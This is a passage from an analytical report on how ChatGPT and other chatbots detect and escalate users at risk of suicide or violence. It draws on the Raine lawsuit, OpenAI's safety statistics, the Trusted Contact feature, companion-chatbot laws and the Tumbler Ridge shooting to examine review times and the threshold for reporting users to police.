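OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its filing that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said the company was trying to find fault in everyone else.

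*Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that need more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Both sides' numbers can be true. The software could have flagged 377 messages while the chatbot suggested outside help more than 100 times. Those referrals are some evidence that the model detected danger, but they are also evidence that referrals weren't enough. Someone who keeps describing suicidal thoughts after dozens of suggestions to seek help probably needs a different response. A crisis line counsellor would bring in a supervisor at that point.

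The court's orders so far have concerned how to organise the litigation, not whether OpenAI knew of the danger or whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court joined the Raine case with 11 others, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

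Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A court could decide that claim without examining how quickly OpenAI should respond to a user in danger.

### How many users write about suicide

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published its first estimates of how common such conversations are. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

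NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 0.15% to 900 million weekly users, which gives more than 1.35 million people a week. Spending five minutes reviewing each person's case would take 112,500 hours a week, or about 2,800 full-time staff. This estimate excludes the time spent on false alarms.

Estimates of something this rare depend heavily on the detector's errors. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 ordinary messages would report a rate of 0.05% even if no user was suicidal. One that missed half the true cases and raised no false alarms would report half the real rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of cases. It doesn't publish the detector's sensitivity or positive predictive value, or say whether it corrected the estimates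 for errors.

Neither figure measures urgency. "Planning or intent" could describe someone who means to act tonight or someone who has had a plan for years, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how many of the 1.35 million need help within hours.

### What 91% compliance measures

OpenAI also reported that an updated version of GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

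OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's standard safety tests, in which a language model grades each reply on "not_unsafe", a measure of whether the reply is free of content that OpenAI's policy disallows.

| Test category | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Neither row matches the rise from 77% to 91%, so that result seems to come from a different test or scoring method. In both cases, though, the score is for the chatbot's reply. Suppose a woman writes that she intends to die tonight, and ChatGPT responds kindly, refuses to give dangerous information and suggests a helpline. That reply would probably pass whether a trained person read her message within five minutes or nobody ever read it, so a service could reach 100% compliance without finding anyone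 in time.

The compliance score also depends on what counts as a good reply, and clinicians often disagree about that. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI describes as "fair" reliability. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree 58% of the time. Correcting for this, 74% agreement would score only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

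The 91% therefore measures how well replies follow OpenAI's own guidelines, as judged by software. The clinicians' direct comparison is better evidence that the replies improved. Across 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model named in the Raine complaint.

The length of a conversation can matter more than the choice of grader. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post quoted in the complaint that the model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. OpenAI later reported that its newer models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

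### Carrying warning signs into later chats

A message that looks harmless by itself can mean something different after an earlier disclosure. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes two changes meant to deal with this. The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in the same conversation, and it introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to another.

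A safety summary is a short factual note that a specially trained model writes when a conversation contains signs of serious risk. If the user starts a new chat and makes a request that could be dangerous given the note, ChatGPT can, for example, refuse the request or steer the user towards support. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

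| Internal test | Improvement in safe responses, suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses, harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The 39% figure is more relevant to safety summaries because the summaries work across conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates for any of these results, so it is unclear how large they are, as with Crisis Text Line's lower miss rate.

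OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect every later chat that uses it. If a user describes a friend's crisis and the summary records it as the user's own, ChatGPT may treat that user's ordinary questions as warning signs. The scores don't measure how often the system failed to write a needed summary, because only existing summaries get a score.

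The summaries are an advance on judging each message alone, but OpenAI describes them as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, and its post doesn't mention using them to decide which users a human reviewer should see first. They also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not connect the two messages from the woman preparing to leave her partner.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

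The change that does bring in other people is Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to roll out a week before it announced the summaries. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
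3. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app notification. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, without including anything from the chat.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, a feature that OpenAI announced after the Raines sued. (Threats to other people can lead to a police referral, which the Tumbler Ridge case takes up.)

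Like Crisis Text Line, OpenAI separates the automatic flag from the more serious decision to involve someone else. A flag may worry the user even if a reviewer rejects it, because the user has already received the notice. Human review guards against erratic triggers like those researchers found in the ChatGPT Health banner, but it can't help people the automated monitoring misses.

Telling the user first respects her choice and gives her a chance to ask for help herself. It could also make some people write less openly, as critics of Facebook's system feared. The brief message protects her privacy, but the contact must then judge how serious the situation is. A friend who learns only that self-harm came up may not know whether to call tomorrow or drive over now, even if the reviewer has read a plan for tonight.

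### How long an hour is

Trusted Contact is one of the few systems for chatbot users with a published target time for human review. Its one-hour target is slow compared with the few minutes that Cerebral and Crisis Text Line reported, but far better than the lack of any review that the Raines allege in their son's case.

The target also covers only part of the wait. Suppose a man writes at 2 a.m. that he can't go on. Software flags the message at once, a reviewer approves the alert at 2.50, and his sister reads it when she wakes at 7. OpenAI has met its target, but nobody has contacted him for five hours. A measure of urgency would have to include all the time from his message until someone reached him.

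| Stage | What OpenAI's announcement gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | The kind of concern that triggers it | Sensitivity, false alarms, number of flags |
| Human review | A target of under one hour | Actual times, share of flags confirmed |
| Message to the contact | The channels and what the message contains | Number sent, share that were mistaken |
| Contact's response | A link to expert guidance | How soon contacts respond, what happens to users |

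OpenAI says that such situations are rare and that no system is perfect. Without figures for at least the second and third rows, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers confirm or reject most flags.

The small team may also be large enough only while enrolment is low. If 1% of 900 million users signed up and 0.15% of those had a flagged conversation each week, reviewers would receive 13,500 cases a week, or about 80 an hour. At five minutes per case, seven reviewers working at all times could keep up. If everyone signed up, OpenAI would need about 670 reviewers working at all times. The real number would depend on where OpenAI sets the threshold for a serious concern. At that scale, the order in which reviewers see cases would matter a great deal, but the announcement doesn't mention any ranking within the queue.

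### A feature that few people may find

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) looked at how users learn about Trusted Contact. ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. A producer who was new to ChatGPT signed up in September, and the app didn't mention the feature during set-up. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested she might be thinking of another app.

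An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature was not yet available in voice conversations. In typed chats, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up once it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The spokesperson reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

A suggestion at that point comes late, because the contact still has to accept an invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought they might be harder for someone very upset to follow. She and her colleagues had run focus groups with people who had lived with suicidal thoughts, and participants wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

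Enrolment could easily matter more than the quality of the detector. The share of people in danger whom Trusted Contact reaches in time is roughly

share enrolled × share flagged × share confirmed by reviewers × share whose contact acts in time

With invented values of 5%, 90%, 90% and 50%, the result is about 2%. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 99% would increase it to only 2.2%, while doubling enrolment would increase it to about 4%.

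The people who enrol may also be those who need the feature least. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. She thinks those who have never told anyone may be reluctant to respond to a chatbot's suggestion. NPR's August report describes one such person, Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months but hid how bad things were from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. She died in February 2025, before the feature existed. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

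For someone like her, the only evidence of danger is in her chatbot conversations, and a system that needs a chosen contact cannot use it. One alternative is to offer a live conversation with a trained counsellor, which requires no chosen contact or other set-up in advance. Wilcox argues that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and worried friends usually lack that training.

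### Other developers' systems

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a simpler arrangement in a December 2025 post on user well-being. A small model scans conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner offers helplines and other human support in the user's country. Including fiction lowers the threshold for showing the banner, which is reasonable when a false alarm only produces an unnecessary banner. As Anthropic described it, nobody reviews the conversation in order to contact someone on the user's behalf, so there is no queue or response time to measure.

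Meta's alerts to parents are closer to Trusted Contact, since Meta's staff also review flagged chats before an alert is sent. Meta's plan to contact emergency services would go further, because Trusted Contact relies on a friend or relative to respond.

### What the companion chatbot laws require

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Each law defines the term in its own way, and it may be debatable whether either covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

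New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer those users to a crisis service when they detect them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

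The California law combines harm detection, which concerns what the chatbot writes, with a duty towards the user. Neither law, as enacted, requires operators to distinguish someone in immediate danger from someone with long-standing suicidal thoughts, to have a person read the conversation, or to reach the user within a set time. Both do require periodic reminders that the companion is not human. New York requires one at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, and California has a similar requirement for users the operator knows are minors.

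From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These reports could provide the first regular public figures on the number of referrals, but like Facebook's counts of emergency referrals, the totals won't show how many users were in danger or how many of them the detector missed.

Both laws define the danger as suicide or self-harm, so an operator could comply fully with either one and still have no way to notice that a user is in danger from another person, such as a woman who writes that her partner is home and the lock is broken.

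## Tumbler Ridge: violent chats flagged, police not told

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at her former school, and then herself. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over violent chats and decided not to tell the police. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the chats, whereas the Raine family alleges that nobody stepped in after software flagged their son's messages. The dispute over Tumbler Ridge is about what reviewers should have to find before they call the police.

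### From the flag to the lawsuits

The table combines OpenAI's statements, court filings and news reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account. After human review, OpenAI bans it but does not tell the police. |
| Unknown | The user opens a second account, which OpenAI does not connect to the first. |
| 10 February 2026 | The shooting takes place. |
| Later in February | OpenAI finds the second account once the shooter's name is public, and gives it to the police. |
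| 21 February | Bloomberg reports the ban. |
| 26 February | OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would now refer the first account to the police. |
| April | Seven victims' families sue OpenAI. |
| 2 September | Thirty more people who were at the school sue. |
| 21 September | British Columbia sues. |

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026). She writes that human reviewers had to decide whether the chats broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that it had considered a referral, but that the chats did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". DW reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised for not alerting the police.

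The plaintiffs give a different account of who made the decision. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). In the September complaints, they allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

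Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. The statements NPR quotes don't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. British Columbia also alleges that they did, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the province's complaint cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province's allegation may therefore not be independent evidence.

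### Two judgements about one account

OpenAI judged that the chats broke its rules, so it closed the account. On urgency, it judged that the chats did not show credible and imminent harm, so it didn't call the police.

These answers don't contradict each other, since someone can break a rule about violent content without planning to hurt anybody. "Credible" also concerns how likely an attack is, while "imminent" concerns how soon it might happen. If the investigators did call the threat credible, managers could have agreed and still found that it failed the test because nothing pointed to an attack soon. Under a rule that requires both conditions, a credible long-term threat leads only to a ban, just as an idle fantasy does.

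A ban keeps someone off the product, at least until they open another account, but it doesn't alert anyone who could protect their potential victims. It also ends the conversation in which reviewers might have seen the danger grow. O'Leary says OpenAI based its decision on what it could see when it banned the account. After the ban, reviewers would have had reason to reconsider only if OpenAI had found the second account.

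### Why "imminent" suits a crisis call better

A crisis line counsellor can ask whether a caller means to act tonight, and has gentler options than calling the police if the caller says no. The counsellor's judgement also only needs to be right for a short time.

OpenAI's reviewers had to judge a danger that may have developed over months, using chats in which no trained person had asked about timing. Someone planning an attack may not have chosen a date. Even a reviewer who knew in June that the shooting would happen in February could have correctly said it was not imminent. Judging imminence more accurately would therefore not have led OpenAI to call the police, unless the user also had an earlier plan that she later dropped.

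A danger can stay below an imminence threshold every day. Suppose a man has a 1% chance of attacking someone in the next 240 days, spread evenly over that time. His chance of attacking in the next 48 hours is about 1 in 12,000. A service that assessed only the next 48 hours would find a tiny risk at every check, although his risk over the whole period is 120 times as high.

Police also need time to act on a report about a possible attacker. They may have to identify the person, find out whether there are guns in the home, and speak to relatives or a school. If this takes three weeks, a warning two days before the attack comes too late. Reviewers should therefore ask how much time is left to prevent the attack, because that time can run out long before the attack looks imminent.

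How safe it is to wait also depends on whether reviewers will get another chance to decide. Suppose failing to report a future attacker is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. If reviewers have a 90% chance of noticing in time that the danger has grown, waiting to report an attacker is only a tenth as bad as never reporting them, and under Elkan's rule reviewers should report now if the probability of an attack is above about 1%. If they won't get a second chance, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Closing an account removes much of the opportunity to notice growing danger, so a company that bans someone for planning violence has a reason to set a lower threshold for telling the police.

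### How OpenAI changed its referral rule

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published before the shooting, said a small team reviewed users who were planning to harm others. It said OpenAI "may" refer a case to the police if the team found an "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

O'Leary's letter describes looser referral criteria, which OpenAI had developed with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before she wrote. They allow that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. She says OpenAI would refer the June account under these criteria.

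In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the process in more detail. Trained staff assess flagged activity in context and decide whether it breaks the rules or suggests that the user may carry out violence. OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria it has not published. The company now says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

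The new rule requires less explicit evidence but keeps the word "imminent". The June account seems unlikely to meet the ordinary meaning of that word, since the attack was about eight months away. Reviewers may now infer imminence from other signs, or they may take the word to mean something closer to "serious". Two reviewers who read it differently could reach opposite decisions about the same chats, much as crisis centres differ in how often they send emergency services.

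The magazine Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a real shopping mall, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, the chats did name a target, though not the one she attacked, which raises another question about what the looser criteria would have changed. Police would have guarded the wrong place if they had concentrated on the mall, but they might have learned more by speaking to the user. The magazine does not describe its sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

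In the February letter, OpenAI also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. Better detection of returning users may matter most for danger that builds slowly, because a second account gives reviewers another chance to judge the risk.

### British Columbia's lawsuit and the federal response

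British Columbia sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. It alleges negligence and argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles chats that could lead to violence.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It is hard to judge whether the telephone call would have prevented the shooting, because that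 depends on what the police and those other services would have done with the warning.

Outsiders can't check the urgency judgement either, because OpenAI has not released the chats. The RCMP says every company it asked for information has complied, but OpenAI refused to give the records to the provincial government. In October the company also challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

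Federal ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. In June the Government of Canada (2026) introduced the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, which would set safety requirements for social media and AI chatbots and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it left out the province's request that AI companies be required to report violent content to the police (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

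The federal government said the Mother Jones report in September raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). B.C. Attorney General Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*).

### Should companies tell the police sooner?

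The main argument for a lower threshold is that the police may know things the company doesn't, such as that the person has guns or that a teacher has already reported a threat. Each piece of evidence may look weak alone, as the separate warnings about the DiDi driver did. An early report would also give the police time to try something milder than an arrest, such as a conversation or a referral to treatment.

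Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A company that chooses its own threshold for reporting may set it too high, because an attack mostly harms strangers, while reporting users can harm the company itself, for example by losing their trust.

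The strongest objection is that attacks are rare. Threat assessment is the practice of judging whether someone who has alarmed others is likely to become violent, and research in this field finds that most people who make threats never carry them out. An explicit threat is also an unreliable sign of who will attack. A 2002 joint study of school attacks by the US Secret Service and Department of Education found that most attackers had not directly threatened their targets beforehand, although in most cases someone else had known of the idea or plan.

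Some attackers may now disclose such a plan to a chatbot. But novelists, gamers and people frightened by their own thoughts also write to chatbots about violence, so a violent chat could be even less likely to precede an attack than a threat made to another person.

The next table compares two reporting rules using invented numbers. Suppose a company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 10 of those users later attack someone.

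| | Report only credible and imminent threats | Report all credible threats |
|---|---|---|
| People reported | 200 | 4,000 |
| Future attackers reported | 3 | 8 |
| Future attackers missed | 7 | 2 |
| Harmless people reported | 197 | 3,992 |

The broader rule finds five more attackers but reports 3,795 more harmless people, or 759 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that ratio if a report led only to a careful phone call, but fewer would if armed officers came to the door each time, especially since the police may not stop an attack even when the attacker is reported.

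Requiring platforms to report violent chats could greatly increase the number of reports. Platforms must already report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Police could then struggle to tell dangerous users from harmless ones in the reports of violent chats, as the child abuse task forces do with theirs.

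Privacy is another objection to mandatory reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It also calls reporting a last resort that works only once harm is imminent, and would rather require companies to assess risks and design safer products. A lower threshold would partly address the timing problem by allowing earlier reports, but it would make the privacy problem worse.

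Users may also stop disclosing violent thoughts if a chatbot might report them to the police. A man who is horrified by such thoughts may want help to avoid acting on them. If fear of being reported keeps him from writing, he loses a possible source of help and the company gets no warning. It is unclear how many people would react this way, but 41% of American adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, which suggests that the effect could be large.

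OpenAI said in its post from before the shooting that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. But someone can be a danger both to herself and to others, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was. Reviewers may then have to choose between a rule against involving the police and a rule for involving them, and a frightened user can't know in advance which they will apply.

Companies could reduce these harms by matching the response to the evidence. A credible threat with no sign of when it might be carried out could go to a threat assessment specialist, who would review it again after a set period and check for new accounts. The company would tell the police if the evidence grew stronger or if it was about to lose the ability to monitor the person. This would take more staff time than a ban, but it would give reviewers an option between doing nothing further and making a police report.

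The Tumbler Ridge case can't show where the threshold should be. In the invented example, the shooter could be one of the seven attackers the narrow rule misses or one of the two the broad rule misses, and no one could tell from her case alone which rule was in use. OpenAI says it would now refer her account, but that doesn't show its current threshold is right, because a rule that reported all 20,000 banned users would also have caught her. Staff who reread her chats today also know about the attack, which makes the warning signs easier to see.

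To estimate a rule's error rates, OpenAI would need to know what happened to the other people it banned and to those it reported. *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but not how many reports the company itself made to the police about violence. OpenAI could publish that number, along with how often the police found a real danger. It could also give reviewers a random sample of old banned accounts, without telling them the outcomes, and compare how many they would report under the old and new criteria. The comparison would show how many more people the looser rule exposes to a police visit, but attacks are so rare that the number the rule prevents would remain uncertain for years.
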